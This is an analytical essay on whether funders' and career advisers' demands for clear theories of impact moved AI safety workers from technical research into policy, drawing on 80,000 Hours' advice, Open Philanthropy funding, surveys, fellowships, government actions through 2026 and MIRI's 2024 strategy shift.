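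The next year, 80,000 Hours' *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research* (2018) listed ten priority paths, starting with AI policy and strategy, followed by technical safety research. It is unclear from the summary whether the order was a ranking. The article also advised readers to choose a career by picking the most pressing problems, identifying what was holding back progress on each, finding careers that would help, considering their personal fit, and then quantitatively estimating the impact of their best options.

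In that last step, 80,000 Hours was telling readers how to make up their own minds, though the step resembles an impact demand. A reader with a poor estimate lost only confidence in the plan. The estimate would also have been hard to make for a policy career, since even specialists disagreed about which policies were good.

80,000 Hours' *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* argued that a significant number of people should prepare for careers in American policy. The advice drew on conversations with three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers and several others. It recommended building expertise, which people could do without having a policy to promote.

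By late 2021, 80,000 Hours was telling readers of its career profile on long-term AI policy that there were perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers but only a handful of people working on policy with a long-term perspective. It again considered the two kinds of work equally important, but policy research was difficult to enter because there were still few mentors or vacancies.

The profile suggested that people who couldn't get a research job should either keep building expertise or aim for government and other policy positions. One reason to aim for these positions was that they had room for hundreds of people.

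### Muehlhauser's advice to prepare first

Muehlhauser gave the clearest argument for choosing a policy career without a specific goal. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he advised people interested in the field to give extra weight to learning about themselves and developing useful skills, because nobody agreed on what to aim for. One good option, he wrote, was to spend many years earning credibility in government or elsewhere. If the field later worked out which policies were beneficial, these people might be able to get them adopted. In the meantime, they would learn about the incentives and constraints officials face, which would help them work out what the goals should be.

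He thought this preparation might matter most in an "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people make the decisions that most affect the outcome of transformative AI. He guessed that if one came before 2100, it would probably begin between 2025 and 2060. He expected many of the decisions to be made by technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, and by leading AI companies. A person who joined a government in 2021 might therefore be senior enough to help when crunch time came.

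Muehlhauser also pointed readers to Open Philanthropy's own Technology Policy Fellowship, which the funder had designed to accommodate people who didn't yet know much about how policy is made. He was more cautious about research into the goals themselves, and in most cases recommended that people first study many subjects, talk to experienced specialists and work in a key government or a leading AI company.

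Muehlhauser recommended influential positions because people could not yet explain what they should do with the influence, which is nearly the opposite of the claim's reasoning. In the same post, he named particular lines of alignment research among the few goals his team had come to think were clearly worth pursuing, so a reader who insisted on a clear goal would have had a better reason to choose technical work.

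His advice was for people already interested in AI governance, though, so it is not evidence that he urged alignment researchers to change fields. A general plan to prepare was still easy to explain, and for many years nobody could show that it had failed.

Some newcomers may have found a plan for a policy career easier to defend than a research project. If so, policy gained people because advisers let them postpone the hard question of what impact they would have. That would support a different claim, that a weaker demand for impact helped policy. The funders' support for policy training would also fit that claim.

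### The 2023 revision

80,000 Hours kept much of this approach when it rewrote its advice after the release of ChatGPT. In the condensed version of its new review, it noted that growing public interest in regulating AI might have opened up opportunities for policies that reduce the risk of catastrophe. It thought parts of the field might be coming to agree on some ideas and cited Muehlhauser's list as an example. But it wrote that there was "no roadmap" and that few concrete, public proposals were ready for governments to adopt.

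Several experts had warned 80,000 Hours that much AI governance research might prove useless. Advocacy had few openings, although 80,000 Hours expected more as public interest grew. It advised people early in their careers to first build skills, contacts and credentials that they could use when an opportunity appeared, rather than aim for a specific job they thought would have a high impact.

Despite these doubts, 80,000 Hours wrote that a governance career could be many people's best chance to have an impact. It cited the high stakes, the shortage of experts and new interest from outside the field. An adviser who mainly rewarded clear theories of impact would have struggled to recommend a career with no roadmap.

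### The nine reasons from August 2024

Technical research took first place in 80,000 Hours' ranking at some point before August 2024, when it swapped places with policy. 80,000 Hours listed its reasons for the change but didn't say how much each one mattered. The table sorts them into five groups.

| Kind of reason | What 80,000 Hours wrote | Does it make the case for policy work easier to state? |
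|---|---|---|
| Peers' opinions and choices | Many experts were increasingly excited about technical AI governance; many people with technical talent were already choosing governance | Slightly, because it mentions specific work on computing power and tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Openings | Jobs had increased sharply and governments were readier to act; governance jobs inside AI companies could be critical | Indirectly, because a person can point to a real job or decision |
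| Neglect and opposition | Governance was less developed than technical research; companies were resisting regulation, so more advocacy might be needed | No |
| Range of risks | Governance could also help with misuse of AI, lasting totalitarian rule and the possible suffering of digital minds | Slightly, because it adds more ways to help, though highly uncertain ones |
| Limits of technical work | Technical researchers might need more time; even after a breakthrough, policies would probably be needed to make companies use it consistently | Partly, because each point is a step in a theory of impact |

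The last group comes closest to supporting the claim. A policy applicant could use either point, arguing for example that a law that slows a dangerous race between companies might give researchers time to finish a safety method, or that another law might require every company to use it. 80,000 Hours wrote that the second idea seemed increasingly feasible. But both points are about what policy could achieve. The applicant would still have to show how they would help get such a law passed, which is the hard part of their case.

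Elsewhere in the same update, 80,000 Hours reported a change that fits the claim better, because it made policy work easier to describe. When it first recommended governance careers, the work was largely researching ideas at an early stage. By 2024 there were "lots of concrete ideas", including rules for testing models, protecting them from theft and deciding who is liable for harm. However, 80,000 Hours did not list this change among its reasons for the new ranking, and its examples of progress were mostly government actions, such as export controls and the European Union's AI Act.

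Advisers' silence about ease of explanation is only moderate evidence against the claim. An adviser might mistake an argument that is easy to follow for a strong one, and then sincerely describe the work as more valuable. An adviser would also be unlikely to publish "we can explain this more easily" as a reason to change careers. The warnings about policy work are better evidence against the claim, because 80,000 Hours kept recommending it while admitting that its benefits were unclear.

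### How a trend can feed itself

Two of the nine reasons refer to other people in the field. 80,000 Hours knew of many technically skilled people who had chosen governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there, and it treated this as a reason for others to consider doing the same. That can be sensible, since these people knew a lot about both options, but their choices are weaker evidence if they didn't make them independently.

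Suppose 20 respected researchers move into policy. Their agreement is strong evidence if each of them studied the question independently, but it shows little more than the opinion of two people if only two studied it and the other 18 followed. Someone who only counts moves can't distinguish these cases. If an adviser then tells readers about the 20 and some of those readers move too, next year's count will be higher although nobody has learned anything new about policy.

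80,000 Hours had also been encouraging technical people to enter policy since 2017, so some of the people it cited may have moved partly on its advice. It didn't say how many had, or whether the experts who were excited about technical governance had formed their views independently. Job growth could similarly lead to more job growth, because new organisations hire staff who go on to start more organisations.

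The neglectedness argument, by contrast, holds that policy work deserves more people because it has so few, which means it weakens with each new arrival. By McAleese's count, the field had nearly as many non-technical staff as technical staff a year after the new ranking. An adviser who relied mainly on neglectedness should then have become less eager to send people into policy, or at least more selective about which policy jobs to recommend.

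### What 80,000 Hours recommended in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its new work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, because it thought companies could plausibly build it by 2030. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but had kept producing new advice on many other problems. The change favoured all AI careers, not only those in policy.

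80,000 Hours argued that people had a limited window to influence AGI before laws and norms were set, a reason that suited policy especially well. It also invited readers to consider whether their work should produce results sooner. That fits poorly with Muehlhauser's suggestion to spend many years gaining credibility, since someone who started in 2025 would have only about five years before 2030. The time pressure also favours short technical projects, so it does not clearly favour policy.

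By June 2026, 80,000 Hours no longer gave the two paths numbered ranks. 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* had more than 20 guides and marked six of them as a "key bottleneck":

- AI safety fieldbuilding, which means getting more people to work on AI risks
- grantmaking
- pandemic prevention
- US electoral politics
- scaling organisations
- technical governance

Technical safety research did not have the label, but neither did AI safety advocacy, congressional staffing, AI policy research or work on AI policy in the US government. So 80,000 Hours seems to have prioritized particular shortages, and most policy jobs were no more of a priority than technical research. The career menu on its website still listed AI governance and policy above technical safety research, but menu order is weak evidence of a ranking.

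80,000 Hours' 2026 profile *Technical governance* describes far more open jobs than qualified people and recommends the path to people with technical backgrounds, even if they had never considered governance. A computer science degree may be enough for some jobs, because many involve explaining AI to officials rather than doing research. The profile also notes that the pay is much lower than in industry and that some of the jobs are less technical than they sound.

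Its main example shows how clear the case for this kind of policy work can be. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips above a certain level of performance. Within months, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to avoid the restriction. A person who understands chips could help write a rule that is harder for companies to evade, so that the policy works as intended. A reader might well find that path to impact easier to explain than an interpretability project's.

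Even here, 80,000 Hours argues from the number of unfilled jobs, much as Brundage had argued from the scarcity of technical people nine years earlier. The example shows that technical skill can help a policy reach its immediate goal. It doesn't show whether restricting chip exports makes a catastrophe more or less likely, which is the kind of uncertainty that worried Muehlhauser.

In its 2026 profile of AI policy work in the US government, 80,000 Hours illustrates that uncertainty with the opioid crisis. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that mainly dealt with prescription drugs, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the larger threat. An AI law could likewise fail to address dangers that emerge after it passes.

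The profile adds that government staff could make AI safety look partisan, give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, or hold back very beneficial technology. Governments change course slowly, so a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report is to correct. Muehlhauser had treated the lack of good goals as a reason to enter government and prepare. Five years later, 80,000 Hours thought that putting ideas into practice was often a bigger obstacle than coming up with them, but it still could not assure staffers that a policy they got adopted would turn out to be good.

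80,000 Hours recommends policy work anyway. It expects the US government to be the most consequential regulator of AI, and it thinks even fairly junior staff can make a big difference because decision makers often defer to them. It seems to have given more weight to the potential size of the effect than to how easily that effect could be demonstrated.

### How independent was the adviser?

The August 2024 update, in which 80,000 Hours put governance first, linked to "AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See", Open Philanthropy's list of the people it hoped would enter the field. With the link, 80,000 Hours disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its largest funder. In 2026 it still named the same organisation as its main funder.

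The two organisations had also exchanged advice for years, so their recommendations of policy careers were not independent. Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy, commented on drafts of the 2017 guide and answered career questions in an appendix. In 2021, Muehlhauser referred readers to several 80,000 Hours articles, though he didn't endorse everything in them. In 2023, 80,000 Hours cited his policy ideas in its revised review.

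Open Philanthropy funded policy organisations, some of which advertised jobs, and 80,000 Hours counted the growth in jobs as a reason to rank governance first. Open Philanthropy's preferences could have influenced the advice this way even if it gave no instructions and nobody at 80,000 Hours considered what their donor wanted. An adviser might also hesitate to discourage work that its main donor supports.

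There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for the new ranking, and later events suggest that its priorities and those of 80,000 Hours did not always match. Open Philanthropy put a great deal of money into technical research in 2025, but the next year 80,000 Hours marked technical governance, and not technical research, as a key bottleneck. If 80,000 Hours had simply followed its funder, it would probably have given technical research more prominence.

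80,000 Hours (2025) also said in September 2025 that it was not currently raising money. This may have reduced any immediate pressure to please donors, but an organisation with one dominant funder will usually need that funder's support again.

The claim depends on why people favoured policy, which the funding link alone does not show. If Open Philanthropy influenced the advice, it could have passed on its belief that the field lacked skilled people, its view that governments were ready to act, or a preference for work with a clear theory of impact. The published advice repeatedly gives the first two reasons. The closest it comes to the third is the chip example from 2026, which appeared after most of the growth in policy staff.

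## What did the people who were advised and trained go on to do?

In 2017, 80,000 Hours' advice seems to have moved about three times as many people toward technical AI safety as toward AI policy. Its *Annual review December 2017* (2017) mentions more than 15 graduate students who were aiming for technical safety research because of the organisation, and describes five people who had turned toward AI policy. Yet its policy guide that year called the two kinds of work equally important.

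The claim's fourth step is that people changed careers in response to what funders and advisers rewarded. The 2017 figures suggest otherwise, but they are small and long predate the growth in policy work that began in 2023. Later figures show that advice influenced many careers, but not whether it changed the balance between the two fields.

### The 2017 career changes

80,000 Hours measured its success by counting "significant plan changes". It recorded one whenever someone reported switching plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Staff rated most changes 0.1 or 1, and gave a 10 to big ones, such as entering a career that 80,000 Hours recommended. They recorded 50 big changes in 2017, up from 19 in 2016.

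More than half of the moves into technical safety followed a similar pattern. The person was in their early to mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and knew about effective altruism but wasn't active in it. They found 80,000 Hours' material on AI safety much more concrete about next steps than other resources, and applied to speak to an adviser. The adviser suggested further reading and introduced them to people in the field.

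Of the five people who turned toward policy, two already worked in government and planned to focus more on AI safety. The other three were at leading universities and had switched to AI policy. Two of those three had decided to do PhDs, in law and political science. 80,000 Hours didn't say what the three had switched from, and it didn't describe any of the five as having left technical safety research.

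The technical recruits liked concrete next steps, and for them the clearer path led to technical work. A reading list and a choice of graduate programmes give a student a plan for next year, but not a theory of impact, which would explain how the work would prevent a catastrophe. A newcomer may not distinguish between the two.

The three-to-one ratio is rough, because the 15 technical people are a running total, while the five policy people may be only that year's. It also depends on where 80,000 Hours' staff looked for people and what those people preferred. Technical safety was the organisation's largest focus area in 2017, because staff thought it was the most urgent work they could contribute to, and a staff member working on AI policy joined only that year.

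Many of the changes were still plans. 80,000 Hours estimated that 30 percent of the people had not yet passed a major milestone, such as getting a place on a graduate programme. Another 30 percent had passed one but were still preparing for the work. Such plans can fall through. 80,000 Hours downgraded seven of the big changes from earlier years in 2018.

### Later counts and their timing

That year 80,000 Hours gave a rating of 10 to 38 new changes and a rating of 100 to ten others, which were larger moves into more senior positions. Its yearly table sorts the changes by rating, not field, so it does not show how many people went into policy. The fall from 50 to 38 in changes rated 10 is also hard to interpret, because staff thought they had probably applied a stricter standard.

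The review describes three people who had made large changes in recent years, two of whom went into AI policy. One was Cullen, a Harvard law student who had planned to work on environmental or prison law, or to earn money in corporate law and give much of it away. An adviser suggested AI policy could be a good fit and put Cullen in touch with specialists. Through them Cullen found an internship, and the Centre for the Governance of AI later offered Cullen a job. The other was Michael Page, who left a legal career, helped run a charity, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and then joined CSET, the Washington think tank that Open Philanthropy had funded.

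Neither of the two people who went into policy here left technical safety to do so. Cullen was choosing between AI policy and other kinds of law, so a demand for a theory of impact could have steered Cullen toward AI policy only by making it look better than prison reform. Moves like this raise policy's share of the field, but they would not mean that people had found interpretability too hard to justify.

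The later totals are larger and less informative, and none of them separates policy from technical work. 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 plan changes by the end of 2022 and estimated that the true number was closer to 2,000. It also knew of 142 people who found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it ran 491 searches for candidates on behalf of employers, and learned of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference.

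80,000 Hours estimated that people usually change their plans one to four years after the year in which they use its services most. People who changed plans in 2023 would therefore mostly have used its advice between 2019 and 2022. The decision to rank governance above technical research came in August 2024, so on this estimate its first effects would have appeared around August 2025. That is too late to explain much of the growth in policy staff between 2022 and 2025, unless people responded much faster than before.

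Individual career advice could have contributed to the expansion of policy work, since many more people received it shortly beforehand. 80,000 Hours held 284 advising calls in 2020, 831 in 2021 and 1,423 in 2022. But those calls also covered technical careers, and the career stories that 80,000 Hours published between 2023 and mid-2025 include that of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher.

### What the surveys asked

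Surveys are the main evidence that advice mattered to people who joined the field. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people what had led them into work it considered a priority for the long-term future. 80,000 Hours (2022) invited anyone who had ever interacted with it to fill in a 20-minute form with only optional questions. The EA Survey covers the whole effective altruism movement, and *Announcing EA Survey 2022* (Moss and Sleegers, 2022) encouraged people to share the link.

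| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What it asked | Result for 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2020 | 217 of 242 invited people | 90% | Several versions of "What was important in your journey towards longtermist priority work?" | Among the strongest influences |
| 80,000 Hours users, 2022 | Volunteers | Unknown, because the invitation was open | Which resource had influenced their career most | 61% named 80,000 Hours |
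| EA Survey, 2022 | Volunteers | Unknown, because people could share the link | Which factors were "important for getting involved in EA" | 58% named 80,000 Hours |

The Open Philanthropy survey had by far the best response rate, helped by a $200 payment for what probably took about three hours. But Open Philanthropy's staff chose whom to invite. They wanted people whose careers seemed especially valuable and had become more promising since mid-2017, and they asked experienced people in several fields for names. Their examples of these fields include technical AI safety but not AI policy. Some of the people who suggested names worked at organisations the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy let 80,000 Hours use the same questionnaire for its own evaluation, but left those responses out of the published results.

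The survey results depended on how the questions were asked. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that respondents gave organisations 60 to 70 percent of the credit when dividing it among a list of 34 organisations, writings and groups. When respondents could also credit conversations with particular people, they gave organisations about 40 percent and those people about 30 percent. 80,000 Hours tied for first in respondents' own written accounts, came fourth when they named their top four influences, and came second when they chose from a list.

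Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, grouped respondents by the work they seemed likely to pursue, with separate groups for AI policy and technical AI work. About 15 percent had clear interests or experience in more than one area, and he assigned each of them to a single group, though he often found the choice arguable. The main published findings combine all the groups, so they do not show whether 80,000 Hours influenced the policy group more than the technical one.

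Rose also warned that the survey mostly captured success stories. A technical researcher who took an ordinary software job after failing to persuade any funder that their work would reduce risk would probably not have been invited to respond. Such a case would be good evidence for the claim, because policy's share of the field rises when technical people leave. Rose also thought most of the influences that respondents reported dated from 2015 to 2018, which was before the period when policy grew fastest.

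The 2022 user survey had a similar bias, since people who had gained from 80,000 Hours' advice had more reason to respond. According to 80,000 Hours, 59 percent of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans. If both organisations count the same person as a success, adding their totals will exaggerate how many careers changed.

80,000 Hours tried to use its user survey to establish what people would have done without its help. Of the 1,021 respondents who said that it had increased their impact, staff identified 266 who had taken a different job or course and who put the chance that they would not have done so without its help at 30 percent or more. That threshold is low. If all 266 had put the chance at exactly 30 percent and were right, the advice would have caused only about 80 of the moves.

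The EA Survey shows how people got involved in effective altruism, not how they chose a career in AI. In 2024, 59 percent of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved, about the same as in 2022. Respondents also reported their career plans, and in one edition more than twice as many were interested in research as in government and policy. But the research category covers all subjects, including AI policy, so the answers can't be used to compare careers in technical AI safety with careers in AI policy.

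### Fellowships and training programmes

A funder can move people into policy more directly by paying them to enter it. Berger and Oehlsen write that Open Philanthropy considers it valuable to support fellowships that help early-career people find work in nonprofits, government offices and AI companies. They also mention support for graduate study, self-study and time to explore a career in AI safety or governance, so training money could help either field.

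Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship, which Muehlhauser recommended in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, was open to people new to policy. So it could hardly have required applicants to explain in detail which policy they would change and how that would reduce risk.

The Horizon fellowships place people in US government offices and think tanks, so nearly every fellow will hold a policy job for a time, whether or not the fellowship changed anyone's mind. The Centre for the Governance of AI's fellowships let people try governance research, so knowing how many stay in the field afterwards would be more informative.

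Technical programmes also train people for governance. MATS, best known for technical research, made 37 of its 186 offers for summer 2026 in policy and strategy or technical governance. If a fifth of that group later worked in governance, they might all be people who had applied for those subjects. Job figures from BlueDot Impact would be ambiguous in the same way, because it teaches courses on both AI safety and governance. To show whether people were leaving technical work, a programme would have to report how many of those who trained for technical research later took policy jobs.

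The best comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed a place. In a hypothetical example, a policy fellowship accepts 20 people and also tracks the 20 runners-up. Two years later, 18 of the fellows and 12 of the runners-up work in policy. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about six of the 18 fellows work in policy because of the fellowship.

The programme would also need to know what the other eight runners-up were doing. If they had become technical safety researchers, the fellowship was probably drawing people away from that field. If they were working at law firms, it was bringing new people into AI safety.

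### Why the same figures fit opposite explanations

Career advisers have the same difficulty, because people who already want to work in policy are more likely to ask for advice about it. Suppose 100 people speak to an adviser and 40 later enter policy. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Advice changes nobody's field | Advice persuades 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to work in policy before the call | 40 | 20 |
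| Wanted to do technical work before the call | 60 | 80 |
| Switched from technical work to policy | 0 | 20 |
| Entered policy | 40 | 40 |
| Entered technical work | 60 | 60 |
| Policy entrants who say the adviser helped | 40 | 40 |

In the first case, the adviser introduced the 40 policy-minded people to employers and helped them prepare for interviews. This did help them, but the same share of the group would have gone into policy without the call. In the second case, the adviser moved 20 people out of technical work. An annual review that counted only career outcomes and satisfied users would show the same results for both cases.

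The people 80,000 Hours advised would often have done well even if the advice had been useless, because of how they were selected. In 2017, it invited readers of its page on AI risk to ask for help, so they were already interested in the subject. Advisers then chose the applicants they were best placed to help and who had the best chance of entering a recommended career. In 2024, there was roughly one call for every seven applications.

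In its 2018 ratings, 80,000 Hours reduced the value of a plan change according to the estimated chance that it would have happened without the organisation's help, or that the person would have reached an equally good job later. The reduction could be 80 percent or more in one case and 20 percent or less in another. Ten similar career changes would count as two after an 80 percent reduction, or as eight after a 20 percent reduction. Staff acknowledged in the review that many people and programmes were often involved, which made it hard to tell whose help had been necessary.

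Some advice only makes a move happen sooner. Page estimated that 80,000 Hours had brought him into this kind of work two years early. If an adviser persuades someone to enter policy in 2022 instead of 2024, the advice adds one person to a count of policy staff in 2023 but none to a count in 2025. Such advice could therefore make policy's share rise earlier without making it larger in the end.

Advisers could learn more by recording each person's preferred career before the first call and checking again a few years later. They would also have to ask why anyone switched, since a person might leave technical work for a better salary or a job in another city. In Cullen's case, 80,000 Hours says the adviser's reason was personal fit and does not mention a theory of impact.

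## How much do government interest and other outside changes explain?

Government interest probably explains more of the rise in policy's share after 2022 than any other single cause, but it cannot explain the policy work that already existed. It also works partly through funders' demands for impact, because a bill in Congress can make funders more willing to believe a policy applicant's theory of impact, as well as create jobs directly.

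US federal policy turned away from the 2023 approach in early 2025, which should have been a good test of how much government interest mattered, but the results were mixed. Two fellowship programmes kept placing people in Washington, while the main funder moved a lot of money into technical research.

### What governments did

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and public attention to AI grew before governments did much about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

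The main government actions came later:

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the federal government.
- **1–2 November 2023:** The UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes at around the same time.
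- **January 2024:** The European Commission set up its AI Office.
- **1 August 2024:** The EU's AI Act came into force.

Muehlhauser published his list of policy ideas in April 2023, six months before the executive order. The new agencies did not exist yet, so he was responding to public attention and the prospect of government action.

Governments were already interested in AI before ChatGPT. Congress created a national security commission on AI in 2018, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. But these efforts mostly concerned military competition and the everyday harms of AI products. Officials began to discuss catastrophic risks in 2023.

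### Before and after ChatGPT

Substantial policy work was already under way before 2023, which suggests that this new interest was not the only cause. 80,000 Hours published its guide to policy careers in 2017. Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CSET in 2019 and was running its Technology Policy Fellowship by 2021. CSET claims that it quickly became the largest research organisation in the world working on AI policy.

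McAleese counted about 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022 and 489 in 2025. Later government interest can therefore explain at most about 389 of the 2025 total, and some of that increase reflects looser counting. Organisations founded before 2023 had 60 percent of the 2025 total. Later government interest may have helped them grow, but it was not why they were founded.

The share of new organisations working on policy was highest from 2018 to 2020, so the events of 2023 cannot have caused that peak. Advisers may have helped cause it by arguing early on that policy work was neglected.

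The share then fell and did not rise again until 2023, when demand for policy skills on 80,000 Hours' job board also increased. Funders and advisers had already been asking about impact for years, so a constant demand for impact cannot explain why the share rose when it did. Government interest can explain the timing if the prospect of new laws was enough to start the rise.

### Who created the jobs?

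In Britain and the EU, governments hired many of the new staff themselves, but the US Congress mostly did not. Irwin (2026) reported in *Transformer*, an online publication about AI, that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI almost four years after ChatGPT's release. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first by hiring a fellow. He said that in other offices, the person who handles AI also handles several other subjects. Most of the technical knowledge comes from the staff of congressional committees.

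Congressional staff did want help with AI policy. Samuel Hammond, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* that staffers often came to him because their boss wanted to do something on AI and had given them no other direction. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, asked why Congress relied on the private sector for expertise when it could hire people itself.

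Privately funded fellowships such as Horizon's have filled part of the gap. A 1970 law lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows' salaries while they work in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A count of people working in Congress could therefore include nonprofit-funded posts as government jobs.

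Horizon told the newspaper that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. If so, applicants probably don't need to say which policy they would promote, let alone how it would prevent a catastrophe. The fellowship helps people into policy careers, but it is a poor example of demands for impact pushing people into them.

TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, is older than the current interest in AI. Its founder, Travis Moore, was a congressional staffer who could not find enough experts to answer technical questions. When he researched the idea in 2013 and 2014, people in Washington generally liked it, but people in the technology industry doubted that anyone would give up a high salary for it. According to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026), the programme has since placed 140 people, and about two-thirds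 of its graduates moved into public service or nonprofits.

One of them, Victoria Houed, applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection. The programme placed her in the Speaker's office, and she later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department. She entered AI policy through an opening in government, and there is no sign that she left technical safety research to do it.

### The federal retreat of 2025

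President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI early in 2025, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *2025 Tech Year in Review* (2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in its review of the year that the emphasis of policy had shifted toward innovation, infrastructure and the spread of AI. If government interest drives policy careers, these changes should have reduced federal policy jobs or moved people to places where lawmakers were still interested in safety.

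California passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, a year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill. The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to fine them from August 2026. In 2026, legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 bills on AI, according to Transformer. That total covers AI bills of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how many people worked on catastrophic risks.

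Congress retreated less than the White House did. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a spending package that largely rejected the administration's proposed cuts to science and technology. It would have provided at least $55 million for AI measurement at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed US safety institute.

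The fellowship programmes also continued. Horizon's call for its 2026 fellows advertised a community of more than 85 colleagues and alumni. The following year's call, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), advertised more than 100. These totals include past fellows, so they show that Horizon kept recruiting, but not whether its yearly intake grew.

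TechCongress placed 15 people in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*, compared with an average of about eight or nine for earlier cohorts. Some of these fellows specialise in subjects such as climate resilience, so the programme is only a rough guide to AI jobs. Still, neither programme shows the fall in placements that a simple version of the government explanation would predict.

Changes in funding are harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving's technical grants rose sharply in 2025. This could mean that it expected less from policy once the federal government had turned away from AI safety, but the rise also came soon after it hired more technical grantmakers. There is no reliable total for its policy grants, so it is unclear whether policy funding fell or grew more slowly than technical funding.

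| Explanation | What it predicted for 2025 and early 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Government demand | Fewer federal openings; people and money move to the states, Europe or technical work | Two Washington fellowships continued; technical grants rose sharply; it is unclear whether policy staff moved |
| Impact demands, if policy is always easier to explain | Policy keeps gaining on technical work | Technical grants more than tripled |
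| Impact demands, if policy is easier to explain only when governments are receptive | Funders become less keen on federal policy and keener on states, Europe or technical work | Technical grants rose sharply; no clear evidence on the rest |
| Doubts that technical work would finish in time | Long technical projects lose support as advanced AI seems closer | Technical grants more than tripled, although not all of the money was for long projects |

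The events of 2025 count most clearly against the second row. They do little to distinguish the first row from the third, because the two predict almost the same thing.

The retreat may also have been too short to have much effect on careers. By June 2026, Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary federal review before release. Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes that month's actions as an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight. The retreat had lasted about 17 months. 80,000 Hours estimates that people usually change careers one to four years after they use its advice most, so some people who lost interest in federal policy in 2025 may not have left yet.

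Government interest may grow further after the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. In an exit poll reported in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But many Democratic candidates had promised action on data centres and digital surveillance, which would not necessarily create AI safety jobs.

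### Why MIRI left technical research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest case of an organisation that moved to policy because it doubted technical work would finish in time. It had worked on alignment since about 2003. In December 2020 its then leader, Nate Soares, wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI scaled back its research and spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans.

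MIRI did not turn to policy during those two years. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained in the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) that it had until recently placed much more hope in a technical solution than in governments, despite the lack of progress. It wanted an international agreement to halt work on AI smarter than humans, but such an agreement seemed obviously hard to pass and enforce.

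Three developments in 2023 changed MIRI's mind. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, so there seemed to be less time. The public and policymakers responded more reasonably than expected to arguments about extinction, including an article in *TIME* by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. And prominent AI scientists, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began warning publicly about the risk. At a Senate forum Bourgon attended that year, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

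MIRI still thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons: less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hope for agreements between governments.

The order of events suggests that MIRI needed both reasons to move to policy. By 2021, doubts about technical work had led it to cut its research, but it turned to policy only when governments and the public seemed ready to listen. Without those doubts, it might have responded to the new interest by doing more technical research. One person who defended the strategy in the comments said they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time.

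Demands from funders seem to have mattered little at MIRI. It had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019, and donations from 2020 and 2021 had left it with plenty of money. In December 2024, it projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). It did not know how many of the donors who had supported its alignment research would fund its communication and policy work.

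The same update gives unusually direct support for the claim's second step. MIRI thought its new strategy might be easier to fund, partly because the case for it was "a lot simpler and less technical" than the case for its old research. It summed up the new case in a few sentences, saying that building superintelligence too early would probably cause a catastrophe, that nobody was ready, that few scientists were telling policymakers so, and that MIRI was well placed to tell them. But MIRI wrote this after it had changed course, and it also thought fundraising might become harder.

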